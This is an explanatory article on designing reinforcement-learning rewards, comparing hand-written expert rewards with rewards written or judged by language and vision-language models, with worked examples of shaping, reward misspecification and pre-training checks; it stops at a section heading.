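# Designing reinforcement-learning rewards from natural-language task descriptions, and comparing them with human-engineered rewards

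## What a reward function does and why it is hard to write

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It receives a number after each action and gradually shifts toward behaviour that brings in higher numbers. The reward function computes those numbers. People usually describe a task in words, such as "lift the cube and hold it at the marker", and someone has to translate that description into code. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote this code. Since about 2023, researchers have also used large language models to write it, and several groups report that the resulting rewards match or beat the ones experts wrote. Such reports need careful reading because the engineer and the model have usually worked from different information.

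### Agent, policy and return

Suppose a simulation contains a robot arm, a table, a cube, and a marker hanging 30 cm above the table. The agent is the program that controls the arm. Twenty times a second, it receives the state (joint angles and the positions of the gripper, cube and marker) and chooses an action, here a small motor command for each joint. The simulator then computes the next state. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It is usually a neural network, and it is the part that training changes. A rollout is one recorded run of a trained policy, for example ten seconds or 200 steps.

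The reward function r(s, a, s′) takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and returns one number. Training does not maximise that number at any single step. It maximises the return, which is the sum over the whole run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 (0.99 is a common choice) and makes early reward count for slightly more than late reward. A good share of the mistakes people make when writing rewards arise because training works on a sum.

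### Sparse and dense rewards

The obvious reward for the cube is 1 on every step when the cube is within 2 cm of the marker, and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward describes the task accurately but makes learning slow. An untrained policy acts at random and almost never grasps the cube, let alone carries it 30 cm into the air. Nearly every rollout returns zero, so training can't distinguish a near miss from an attempt that came nowhere close.

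A dense reward gives a graded number at nearly every step, so learning can start at once. Designers usually build one as a weighted sum of components, such as how close the gripper is to the cube, how high the cube is, and how close the cube is to the marker. Each component is a guess about how to do the task, and training maximises the sum even if the guess is bad.

Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every step on which the fingers touch the cube. Over 200 steps, an arm that rests its fingers on the cube collects 100 (ignoring the discount). An arm that tries to lift needs perhaps 40 steps, then collects 1.5 a step for the remaining 160 if the lift works, for a total of 260. If it fumbles and knocks the cube off the table, it gets 20. Trying to lift earns more on average only when it succeeds more than a third of the time, and a half-trained arm succeeds far less often than that. A perfect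 lift still has the highest return, but training may well settle on resting the fingers.

Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) give two standard examples of how extra rewards can draw an agent away from its task. A bicycle-riding agent that earns extra reward for balancing may learn to ride in circles if turning toward the goal risks a fall. A soccer robot that earns extra reward for getting the ball can collect so much of that reward that scoring hardly matters.

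### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Adding reward to guide learning goes by the name of reward shaping, and there is one form of it that provably does no harm to the optimum. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. The new reward is then

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

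For the cube, Φ could be minus the distance from the cube to the marker, in metres. If we ignore the discount, moving the cube 10 cm closer gives a reward of 0.1 and moving it back gives −0.1, so a round trip adds up to zero. Resting the fingers on the cube also gives zero.

In general, the extra terms mostly cancel when they are added up along a run with their discounts. Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the total after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first part shrinks to zero as n grows (for runs that stop, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero). The remaining −Φ(s₀) depends on where the run began, not on the policy. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same constant, and the best policy stays the best.

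Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Not everyone uses potential-based shaping, partly because the theorem concerns the best policy, and training in practice stops short of it. A poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged but still makes learning slow. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally, though they were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. Robotics has mostly stayed with ordinary shaping, which doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

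### The reward and the success measure

Once a reward function includes extra terms to help the arm learn, its return no longer measures how well the arm does the task. Multiplying the reward by two also doubles the return, even if the arm moves exactly as before. Comparing two reward functions therefore requires a separate success measure, F. For the cube, F might be 1 if the cube stays within 2 cm of the marker for the last two seconds of a rollout and 0 otherwise.

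Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this separation into a search problem. In the notation that later work uses, the task is to find the reward function R that maximises

E[F(A(R))]

Read it from the inside out. R is one candidate reward, for instance a weighted sum of the three distances in the cube example. A is the entire training procedure, with its algorithm, network size, learning rate and number of steps; it takes R in and gives a policy back. F scores that policy. E is an average over whatever chance decides, such as where the cube starts and which random numbers the training run draws. (In the original, F scores the agent's whole lifetime, including the fumbling while it learns. Later systems mostly score the finished policy.)

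The formula does not require R to resemble F. Singh and his co-authors showed how much the two can differ in a small grid world called Hungry-Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry, and drinking does not directly add to it. However, the agent cannot eat when it is thirsty, and thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and the researchers tried 3,240 such functions. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being hungry alone (−0.01). That difference of 0.04 led the agent toward water early on. Rewards with no thirst penalty did worse. Rewards with a large one also did worse, because they kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

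*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the longer treatment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, notes that if the permitted rewards include a copy of F, the best of them can never do worse than that copy and often does better. But "best" is always relative to A, so the formula can't identify a reward that is good independently of A.

### How experts write rewards

Practitioners solve this problem by hand, mostly through trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) polled 24 people who had designed a reward function in the previous year, and 22 of them (92%) had refined it by trial and error. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written, and eighteen judged their attempts by watching the trained agent. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review of published driving rewards, found that trial-and-error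 design was pervasive in that field too.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the poll for another widely repeated figure, that 89% of respondents call their own rewards suboptimal. The counts in the poll's appendix suggest 83%, since four of the 24 respondents reported seeing no suboptimal behaviour after training. The question was also about the agent's behaviour, which can be suboptimal for reasons other than the reward. Faced with a plateau, thirteen respondents had changed the reward and eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings.

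Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could. Participants chose the four reward numbers, the algorithm and its settings. Although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward, 97% of the participants shaped the reward. The researchers computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy under the sparse one. Only 47% of the rewards passed this check for every placement of food and water.

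The usual cause was forgetting that the agent's rewards are added up over 200 steps. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from worst to best and assigned numbers to match. One of them gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for neither. The ranking looks sensible, but an agent standing at the water collects 0.3 every step, so the best policy is to drink forever.

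The study also found that a reward tuned by trial and error fits the algorithm its designer happened to be using, a problem Booth and colleagues call overfitting. This finding matters more for comparing humans with machines than the study's other one. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards with one simple algorithm, ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They also ran 107 rewards that participants wrote with four different algorithms each, and the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. One reward produced about 232,000 fed steps during training with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C.

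Some of that near-zero correlation is probably noise, since the order among thousands of mediocre rewards means little. The extreme cases are less likely to be noise, because the gaps remained after the researchers retrained them many more times. Among the human participants, 68% overfitted, meaning that a reward they had tried and discarded clearly beat their final choice on at least one of three standard algorithms. That criterion is easy to meet, and averaging across the three algorithms lowers the figure to 46%. All of these results also come from one toy world. Still, an expert reward that ships with a benchmark has normally been chosen by the same kind of trial and error, so there is little reason to expect it to be the best reward for a different algorithm.

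### Automated search before language models

Computers can also do the search that experts do by hand, and they did it long before they could read a task description. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried every combination of reward values on a grid, 3,240 in Hungry-Thirsty and about 54,000 in a second world where the agent finds food in boxes. In 2010 Niekum, Barto and Spector replaced the grid with genetic programming, which keeps a population of small programs, mutates and recombines them, and retains the ones that score well on F. In Hungry-Thirsty the evolved programs beat the best grid reward because they could use values between the grid points.

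In 2019, two projects named AutoRL took the more conservative approach of using an optimiser to tune the weights of a reward template that a person had written. Faust, Francis and Mehta applied it to simulated walking robots, and Chiang and colleagues applied it to robot navigation. Such methods usually fix the reward before tuning the neural network. The overfitting results suggest that this order is a mistake, and Booth and colleagues recommend tuning the reward and the network together.

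All of these methods needed a person to choose the variables, fix the template or the building blocks of the programs, and write F. The search did not use the sentence describing the task. A language model, by contrast, can read that sentence and propose a whole program, including components no template contained.

### Four meanings of "specified in natural language"

Papers on language-model rewards often say that the user specifies the task in natural language. This can refer to at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how much the language determines the reward.

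1. Text alone. The reward writer gets "lift the cube and hold it at the marker" and nothing else. It has to guess what the simulator measures, how close counts as "at", and how long counts as "hold".
2. Text plus variable names. The writer also sees a list such as `cube_pos`, `marker_pos` and `gripper_pos`. It can now write code that runs, but it must still guess whether `cube_pos` means the cube's centre or its base. The list is also a hint, since someone decided which quantities were worth including.
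3. Text plus environment code. The writer reads how the simulator computes each variable, how high the table is, where the cube starts and what ends a run. If the code ends a run when the cube drops below the table, the writer learns that dropping it matters, which the sentence never mentioned.
4. Text plus a success measure written by someone else. The system trains a policy on each candidate reward, scores the policies with F, and keeps or revises the winners.

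The fourth arrangement is usually added to the third, as in Eureka. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which reimplements 14 published methods in a common framework, classes them as supervised or unsupervised by whether they have access to the benchmark's score during the search. With F in the loop, the description no longer has to specify the whole task. A model can misread the sentence, propose 16 rewards based on that misreading, and still end up with a decent one, because F is used to select it. For the cube, F already includes the 2 cm tolerance and the two-second hold, which are missing from the sentence.

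## Writing reward code from a task description

To turn a sentence such as "lift the cube and hold it at the marker" into reward code, a model has to decide which variables the code should read, which formulas to apply to them and how heavily to weight each component. A person can settle some of these questions in advance with templates, ready-made functions or notes about the simulator. This gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake but narrows the range of tasks the reward can describe. Systems published since 2023 have balanced these effects differently, and the earliest one described below required the most preparation.

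### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, fixed the shape of the reward before the model saw any task:

R(s, a) = −Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ is a residual, a quantity that reaches zero when the robot has done one part of the task. When a robot dog has to raise its body, for example, the residual is its current height minus the target ψᵢ, here the desired height, which the model fills in. The function nᵢ turns the residual into a penalty (in practice its square), and wᵢ weights that penalty, so the highest possible reward is zero.

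GPT-4 turns the sentence into this formula in two calls. The first call gives it the user's sentence and a template with blanks. The template for a robot hand starts with a line specifying what the palm should move close to, chosen from a list that includes an apple, a box and a drawer handle. The next line specifies an object and what it should be close to, which can be nothing. Optional lines specify lifting an object to some height, rotating it, or opening a drawer or a tap. The model only picks from the lists and fills in the numbers.

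In the second call, GPT-4 turns the completed template into calls to functions that the researchers wrote. Suppose someone has added a cube and a marker to the list of objects. The result would look something like this:

```
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "cube")
set_l2_distance_reward("cube", "marker")
```

Both terms have a default weight of 5, so the reward is −5 times the sum of the squared distances from palm to cube and from cube to marker. With the palm on the cube and the cube 30 cm below the marker, the reward is −0.45 per step.

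Yu and colleagues use this reward for model predictive control rather than to train a policy. A computer simulates possible actions a short way into the future, carries out the start of the best sequence and then plans again. Because it looks ahead, a planner can sometimes succeed with a reward that gives trial-and-error learning too little help, which matters when other researchers borrow the method for reinforcement learning.

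The researchers made part of the reward design themselves, much of it through the template. When they left the template out and asked for code directly, the model's rewards for opening a drawer often had no term for bringing the hand to the handle. The template requires a line about the palm, so whoever wrote it in effect supplied this term. The researchers also chose the weights to make the terms roughly equal in size, and the model can only switch a term off. They supplied the robot's dimensions too. The prompt for the dog gives its height as 0.3 m on four feet and 0.65 m standing upright.

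The method cannot reward anything that lacks a ready-made term, such as gripping firmly. The reward also cannot change over time, so a single reward cannot express "lift it, wait, then put it down". Users worked around this by giving one instruction after another, for example to put an apple in a drawer, with a new reward each time. A new type of robot also needs a new template. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the method as a baseline for Eureka, they had to write ten sets of templates and functions, one for each of nine tasks and one shared by 20 two-handed tasks. They also had to drop numerical targets, because many of the simulated tasks pick a new random target during training.

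### Describing the environment as Python classes

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write ordinary Python instead of choosing from a list of terms. A person who knows the simulator first describes it as a set of Python classes. The robot has a gripper position, joint velocities and a function that checks whether it has grasped a given object. The cube has a position, a velocity and a half-width of 0.02 m. Comments explain the units and what each function returns.

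The prompt also lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, a penalty on large actions, and any extra constraints implied by the instruction. It includes advice to write the reward in stages with nested if-else statements, and it names useful functions for working with rotations. The task follows, for example "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters." Some of the instructions are less like everyday speech. The one for turning on a tap defines success in the simulator's own variables, adding that the task is finished when the handle's `qpos` (joint position) exceeds its target `qpos`.

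The system runs the model's code and sends back any error message so the model can try again. Xie and colleagues report that this cut the error rate from about 10% to near zero. To see what goes wrong without retries, they read 100 rewards written without an example and 100 written with one. Thirteen of the first group and ten of the second had errors. Most of these involved names, such as using a property that belongs to a different class (six and four) or one that doesn't exist (three and two). Three in each group were errors of syntax or array shape.

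The prompt can also include an example. To choose one, the system searches a library of earlier instructions paired with working reward code and adds the pair whose instruction is most similar to the new one. The researchers first removed the task's own expert code from the library, but the remaining examples also came from experts, so the prompt could still show how an expert had structured and scaled a related reward.

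The Lift Cube rewards in the appendix show how much that can matter. The table gives the reward per step for one sample of each kind, leaving out the small penalty on actions.

| Situation | Model, no example | Model, one example | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper 5 cm from the cube, cube on the table | −0.09 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Cube gripped, still on the table | 0.13 | 2.24 | 1.25 |
| Cube held still at the success height | 0.19 | 5.00 | 2.25 |

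Going from gripping to lifting adds about twice as much as going from approaching to gripping in the expert reward, but less than a third as much in the reward written without an example. Comments in that code label approaching, grasping and lifting as stages, but the code adds all the terms together and gives lifting a small weight. An arm that has learned to grip the cube therefore gains little extra reward for lifting it, and risks losing its grip if it tries.

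The same sample contains a less obvious mistake. In the expert code, the cube counts as lifted when its centre reaches 22 cm, which is the 20 cm lift plus the cube's half-width. The model's code compares the centre with 20 cm and gives its highest reward there, so an arm that maximised this reward would hold the cube 2 cm too low to succeed. Holding it at 22 cm would reduce the reward by only 0.006 per step, so a trained policy might still succeed, but the reward gives it no incentive to. The code runs without errors, so retries can't fix this.

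Free-form Python can express conditions that a weighted sum cannot. To test how much these conditions matter, Xie and colleagues removed every if-else statement from expert rewards for six tasks, leaving a sum of terms. The stripped rewards failed on the three harder tasks. On the three easier ones, they did about as well as the rewards the model wrote without an example. Python code can also measure the distance from a gripper to the nearest point on a chair's surface, whereas the template method treats the chair as a single point. The reward can still use only what the person writing the classes chose to include.

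### Reading the simulator's code

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues replaced the hand-written environment description with source code from the simulator. A script extracts the part that computes the agent's observations and pastes it into the prompt without any reward code. This shortens the prompt and keeps the simulator's internals out of it. The extracted code also gives the model more information about the task than a list of variables would, which complicates later comparisons with experts.

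The rest of the prompt is the same for every task except for the task sentence. It contains an instruction to write a reward function that will help an agent learn the task, and a sample first line with two inputs, an object position and a goal position. The function must return the total reward and each named component. Its inputs must be variables that exist in the environment, with the correct types. The prompt also includes a suggestion to pass components through an exponential to keep them in a fixed range. Each component transformed this way needs its own "temperature", a named number that controls how sharply the component falls off.

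One of the published first drafts is for a simulated robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Written a little more compactly, its body is:

```
rot_diff        = |object_rot · goal_rot − 1| / 2
rotation_reward = exp(−20 × rot_diff)
rotation_temp   = 20.0
total_reward    = rotation_reward
```

The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, four numbers whose squares add to 1. The first line multiplies each of the object's four numbers by the corresponding number for the goal and adds the products. If the two sets are identical, the sum is 1, so `rot_diff` is 0. The second line turns the difference into a reward of 1 at the goal, 0.71 when the object is 30 degrees off and 0.05 when it is 90 degrees off. The reward gives the hand consistent guidance once the object's orientation is fairly close to the goal, but almost none when the object is upside down.

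The third line defines `rotation_temp`, the temperature required by the prompt, but the code never uses it. The second line hardcodes 20 instead, so changing `rotation_temp` would have no effect, but the model's explanation of the code describes the difference as scaled by `rotation_temp`. The last line makes this single component the whole reward, so no term rewards keeping the fingers near the object or penalises dropping it.

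The first line also contains a mathematical error. Reversing the sign of all four numbers in a quaternion leaves the orientation unchanged. If the simulator stores the object's orientation with the opposite signs to the goal's, the products add up to −1 and the reward drops to about two billionths, even though the object is oriented exactly as it should be. The orientation formula that Ma and colleagues wrote for their template baseline avoids this problem by using a distance that is the same for both signs.

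Even so, a policy trained on the draft reached up to 9.29 target orientations in a row. The model then received the training statistics and wrote a second version, which added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Above a speed of 5, the penalty is exp(−10 × (speed − 5)), which shrinks as the object spins faster, from nearly 1 just above the threshold to 0.37 at 5.1 and 0.007 at 5.5. The score still rose to 10.43, but each score comes from a single training run, so the difference may be noise.

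Since the model writes free-form code, it can use stages, products, thresholds or anything else Python allows. Its code often fails to run, so Ma and colleagues asked for 16 drafts at once. If each draft had an independent 70% chance of failing, the chance of all 16 failing would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In every environment they tried, at least one of the first 16 ran. A person still has to supply a simulator with readable code, a sentence describing the task, and the success measure used to pick the best draft.

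The task sentence can be unreliable. Many of Eureka's task sentences came from the benchmark's own documentation. The sentence for DoorOpenInward describes closing an open door, but the task's success measure requires a handle distance above 0.5, which appears to mean an open door. A model that followed the sentence would write a reward for the opposite behaviour, and only F would expose the error.

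### Writing a measure of progress instead of a reward

Many of the mistakes so far involve numbers, such as a weight that is too small or a penalty with the wrong shape. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (Sarukkai, Shacklett et al., 2024) addresses this with ProgressCounts, a method in which the language model doesn't choose most of the numbers. The model writes a function that measures progress on the task, and a fixed procedure turns that measurement into a reward.

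The model receives a code description of the environment's variables, a short task description and a small library of helper functions, such as one that computes distances. It splits the task into parts and returns a number for each, with a note on whether that number should rise or fall. For the cube, the two numbers could be the distance from gripper to cube, which should fall, and the cube's height, which should rise.

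The procedure then estimates the range of each number, cuts it into bins (finer ones for later parts of the task) and adds the bin numbers together. This gives every state a single bin b. Training keeps count of how often the agent has visited each bin, written c(b), and the reward is

R_total = R_task + λ / √c(b)

where λ is a constant that the researchers set once per benchmark. A bin the agent has visited four times earns 0.5λ, and one it has visited 10,000 times earns 0.01λ. An arm that keeps hovering over the cube soon earns almost nothing for it, while lifting the cube 5 cm for the first few times earns a lot. No one has to decide how much lifting should count relative to reaching.

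ProgressCounts still needs R_task, the benchmark's human-written sparse reward, to define success, especially for "hold it at the marker". The novelty bonus shrinks while the cube stays in place, so only R_task encourages the arm to keep it there. The bonus also depends on how rare a bin is, not on whether it represents more progress, so dropping the cube somewhere unusual earns it too. Adding the bin numbers together also loses information, because three levels of reaching with no lifting fall in the same bin as one level of reaching with two of lifting.

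Each task still requires a little human work. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate that a practitioner can write the helper library in minutes and reuse it across a whole family of tasks. They also acknowledge that the library gives the model hints about which calculations are useful. The model writes four progress functions, and the researchers train a policy with each and keep the policy that succeeds most often.

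### Listing every variable

Eureka's prompt produces worse drafts when the environment has many variables. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a robot hand that uses touch sensors to rotate an object without letting it rest on the palm. The simulation had over 70 variables, compared with about ten in Eureka's examples. With Eureka's original prompt, models often wrote code with syntax errors or variables of the wrong type.

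The likely reason is the sample first line in that prompt. It shows two example inputs, so the model has to search the environment code for the variables it needs, reproduce their names exactly and work out the type of each. The version of Python used here rejects a function if it declares a number as an array. This is manageable with ten variables, but with 70 there are many more similar names to confuse. Field and colleagues replaced the sample with a complete first line listing every available variable and its type. The model can then copy what it needs and ignore the rest.

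They report that this greatly reduced code failures. With the final prompt, 93% of the rewards generated by DeepSeek-R1 and 92% of those by o3-mini ran, but only 63% of those by GPT-4o and 45% of those by Llama 3.1 did.

With the full list as the only change, none of the five models tested wrote a reward that solved the task, even when the code ran. Field and colleagues' other change concerned the success bonus. They explain that Eureka adds a fixed bonus to whatever reward the model writes. (If this was also true of the hand-rotation draft above, its single component was not the only reward used in training.) A bonus of 10 far outweighs a reward that averages 0.1 per step but has little effect next to one that averages 1,000. The researchers therefore gave the model the success bonus and a penalty for early failure as two variables that it could scale to fit the rest of its code, without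 revealing the conditions that trigger them.

Policies trained on GPT-4o's rewards solved 84% of episodes with both changes and none with either change alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini showed the same pattern, but with lower success rates of 31% and 28% with both changes. For Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, the success rates were 10% and 16% with the bonus and penalty alone, and adding the list of variables made no difference.

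The resulting code can express any reward that Eureka's can, and can also include a well-scaled reward for success, although the model is never given the definition of success. People still wrote that definition and the series of targets that the hand works through during training. Field and colleagues also tuned the task description. They tried simpler versions, which were not clear enough, and more detailed ones, which they felt introduced human bias, and settled on a sentence close to the one describing the human-designed baseline.

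### How plausible code can teach hovering

Suppose a model reads "lift the cube" and writes this reward:

r = exp(−10d) + w · lifted

Here d is the distance from gripper to cube in metres, and `lifted` is 1 when the cube is off the table and 0 otherwise. Both terms make sense, and the code is syntactically valid. But nothing in the sentence indicates what w should be, so the model's value for it is a guess.

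Without discounting, an arm that hovers 2 cm from the cube for 100 steps earns exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, per step, for a total of about 82. Hovering is easy and carries no risk.

Now suppose the arm tries to lift and succeeds half the time. In a successful attempt, it keeps the reach term at 1 throughout and holds the cube up for 80 steps, which earns 100 + 80w. In a failed attempt, it knocks the cube away and earns 0.1 per step, for a total of 10. The average is

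½(100 + 80w) + ½(10) = 55 + 40w

This exceeds 82 only when w is above about 0.67. With a plausible weight of 0.5, an attempt to lift earns 75 on average and hovering earns 82, so training will tend to favour hovering.

The threshold also depends on how skilled the arm already is. If the arm succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, w must exceed about 2.5, and if it succeeds in a tenth, w must exceed 7.9. An arm that succeeds 80% of the time does better by lifting whenever w is positive, but it has to become that skilled first. As with the arm that rests its fingers on the cube, a perfect lift still has the highest return, so reading the code isn't a reliable way to judge the reward.

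One fix is to raise w, though a very large weight may lead the arm to fling the cube into the air. Another is to use potential-based shaping with exp(−10d) as the potential, so that hovering for 100 steps would earn less than 1 in total.

### Checks before training

Finding mistakes in reward code by training a policy is slow. Training took Xie and colleagues about half an hour per task on one benchmark and up to ten hours on another. To save time, they suggest examining what the code means before training, and several checks take only seconds.

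The simplest check on generated reward code is to confirm that it parses, uses only permitted variables and runs. Perez, Proux and colleagues (2023), in *LARG2, Language-based Automatic Reward and Goal Generation*, ran each generated function on placeholder inputs. If it failed, they sent the code and error message back to the language model and asked it to fix the code. In the example they print, the code had mixed data stored on the GPU with data stored on the CPU. They also reduced the chance of errors by writing the general parts of the reward themselves, including a bonus for lifting and a penalty on actions, and leaving only the task-specific part to the model.

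The shape of the reward function's output needs a separate check because a wrong shape doesn't always cause an error. Many simulators run thousands of copies of a task at once, and the function should return one reward for each copy. If the generated code doesn't specify which dimension to sum over, it may return a single number for all of them. The software can then apply that number to every copy, so a robot arm that lifted its cube gets the same reward as one that dropped it.

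The values should also be finite, even in unusual states. Dividing by a distance fails when the distance reaches zero, and so does taking its logarithm. One of the cabinet-opening rewards in *Text2Reward* avoids this by adding 0.00001 to the distance first. Exponentials can also become very large. A reward that Eureka produced for a running humanoid used the exponential of the robot's forward speed, which is 2.7 at 1 m/s and about 22,000 at 10 m/s. Testing the function with extreme values shows whether one component can overwhelm the others.

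None of this tests whether the reward fits the task. Perez and colleagues asked the model to write tests for its own function, checking that the reward has the right sign and that the success signal is correctly 1 or 0. They used such tests to judge the goal positions that the model generated for nine tasks, and three failed, including the one for "Move a cube at 20cm above the center of the table." Without the tests, these errors would have been easy to miss, because the researchers measured success against the generated goals, so a policy that reached a wrong goal would still have counted as successful. But because the same model writes both the function and the test, it may make the same mistake in both if it misunderstands the task description.

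A stronger check is to score recorded or hand-scripted runs whose quality is already known and confirm that the better runs get higher returns. This would catch several of the mistakes above. A run that holds the cube's centre at 22 cm should score higher than one that holds it at 20 cm. An object in the right orientation should earn the full reward whichever sign its quaternion has. Fast spinning should be penalized more than slow spinning.

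For the hovering example, a person could script a clean lift, a hover and a fumble. With w at 0.5, these score 140, 82 and 10, which is the right order. But the order is right for every positive w, so a reward that teaches hovering would still pass this check. Comparing the hover with a mixed batch, half clean lifts and half fumbles, reveals the problem before any training, because the batch averages 75 and the hover scores 82. The 50% success rate is a guess, though, and at 25% even a weight of 2 would fail the same comparison.

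## Using a model's judgement as the reward

Some tasks have no convenient quantities from which code can compute a reward. A half-folded cloth, for example, is represented by a mesh of points rather than a single position like a cube's. It is hard to write a formula that separates a neat fold from a crumpled one, although most people can easily see the difference. Several groups have therefore used a model to compare a text or visual record of the agent's behaviour with the task description, and used the model's judgement as the reward.

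### A yes or no for each episode

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, asked GPT-3 whether an episode (one full run) had achieved what the user wanted. Their reward is

r = g(LLM(ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃, ρ₄))

The four inputs are pieces of text joined into one prompt: ρ₁ describes the task, ρ₂ gives the user's aim, ρ₃ describes the episode, and ρ₄ is a question about whether the episode met that aim. The function g converts the model's reply into 1 or 0.

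Using a model's judgement as the reward suits aims that are easy to name but hard to define. In the negotiation game DealOrNoDeal, two players divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages, and the researchers wanted agents that bargained in a particular style, such as "stubborn" or "versatile". They prompted GPT-3 with three example negotiations, each with a short explanation, and it labelled 90% of episodes correctly. Agents trained on its labels showed the right style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the true reward. A conventional classifier trained on the same three examples labelled 50% of episodes correctly, and agents trained on its labels showed the right style 33% of the time.

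For the cube, ρ₃ might read "the gripper closed on the cube, and the cube ended 1 cm from the marker". Kwon and colleagues hand-wrote a program for each task to produce this text, so a person still chooses which variables the text includes. The reward is also sparse, which slows learning.

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a graded reward at every step from CLIP. CLIP is a pair of neural networks that turn images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its training makes the embedding of an image point in nearly the same direction as the embedding of its caption. If x is the embedding of the current camera image and g that of the task description, both scaled to length 1, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

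R = x · g

Much of what an image contains, such as the floor and the lighting, has nothing to do with the task. Goal-baseline regularisation tries to discount it. The user writes a second sentence describing the scene in its neutral state, for example "a humanoid robot" to go with the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". The method draws a line L through the embeddings of the two sentences and computes

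R = 1 − ½‖α·proj(x) + (1 − α)·x − g‖²

where proj(x) is the point on L closest to x. The formula is easier to read after splitting the distance into two parts at right angles:

R = 1 − ½[d² + (1 − α)²e²]

Here d is the distance along the line from proj(x) to the goal, and e is the distance from x to the line. Setting α to 0 gives the plain cosine. Setting it to 1 ignores everything off the line, which may include something that matters. At 0.5, e² keeps a quarter of its weight. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values beat both extremes.

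They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, using one sentence for each and no regularisation. A human rater counted a run as successful if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. Kneeling, the lotus position, the splits, standing up and raising the arms all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%, and crossed arms and standing on one leg reached 0%. (The simulated feet are round, so standing on one leg may be impossible.)

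The kneeling result depended heavily on how the scene looked, so although the method removes the work of writing a reward, it adds some work on textures and camera placement. Success was 36% with the simulator's default colours. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Three smaller CLIP models produced no successful policy.

### Choosing between two images

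A VLM can also give an image a score from 0 to 1 directly, but these scores are noisy. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this on a drawer-opening task. The reward model they fitted to the scores output 0 throughout, probably because nearly all the scores were 0. Their own method only has the VLM choose which of two images is closer to the goal.

The policy acts for a while and stores images of what happened. The system draws random pairs, and the VLM first describes and compares the two images, then names the better one or reports no difference. The system discards the undecided pairs and fits a small neural network r to the rest, using the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

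P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the network assigned to the VLM's choice. Suppose the network gives a reward of 2 to an image of the cube at the marker and 1 to an image of the cube on the table. It then assigns a probability of 0.73 to the VLM choosing the first image. The loss is 0.31 if the VLM chose that image and 1.31 if it chose the other, in which case training pushes the two rewards toward each other. The policy then trains on rewards from the updated network and produces new images, and the cycle repeats.

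Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding 10 to every reward would fit the choices equally well. This does no harm when every run lasts 200 steps, but if success ends the run, a large added constant encourages the agent to delay success.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, including folding cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water. It beat CLIP similarity and raw VLM scores on all seven. On six, it matched or beat a version in which the benchmark's expert reward picked the better image. This is a weaker result than matching the expert reward itself, because that version used the expert reward only to label pairs. The researchers made the robot arm invisible in the three robot-arm tasks to help the VLM, and switched from Gemini-Pro to GPT-4V for the cloth task.

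Later methods change what they ask the model or how they use its answers. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) asks the model for absolute ratings instead of comparisons. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) fits a second network that compares the current image with an earlier one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the fitted network as the potential in potential-based shaping, which makes wrong labels less harmful.

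### Models trained to score robots

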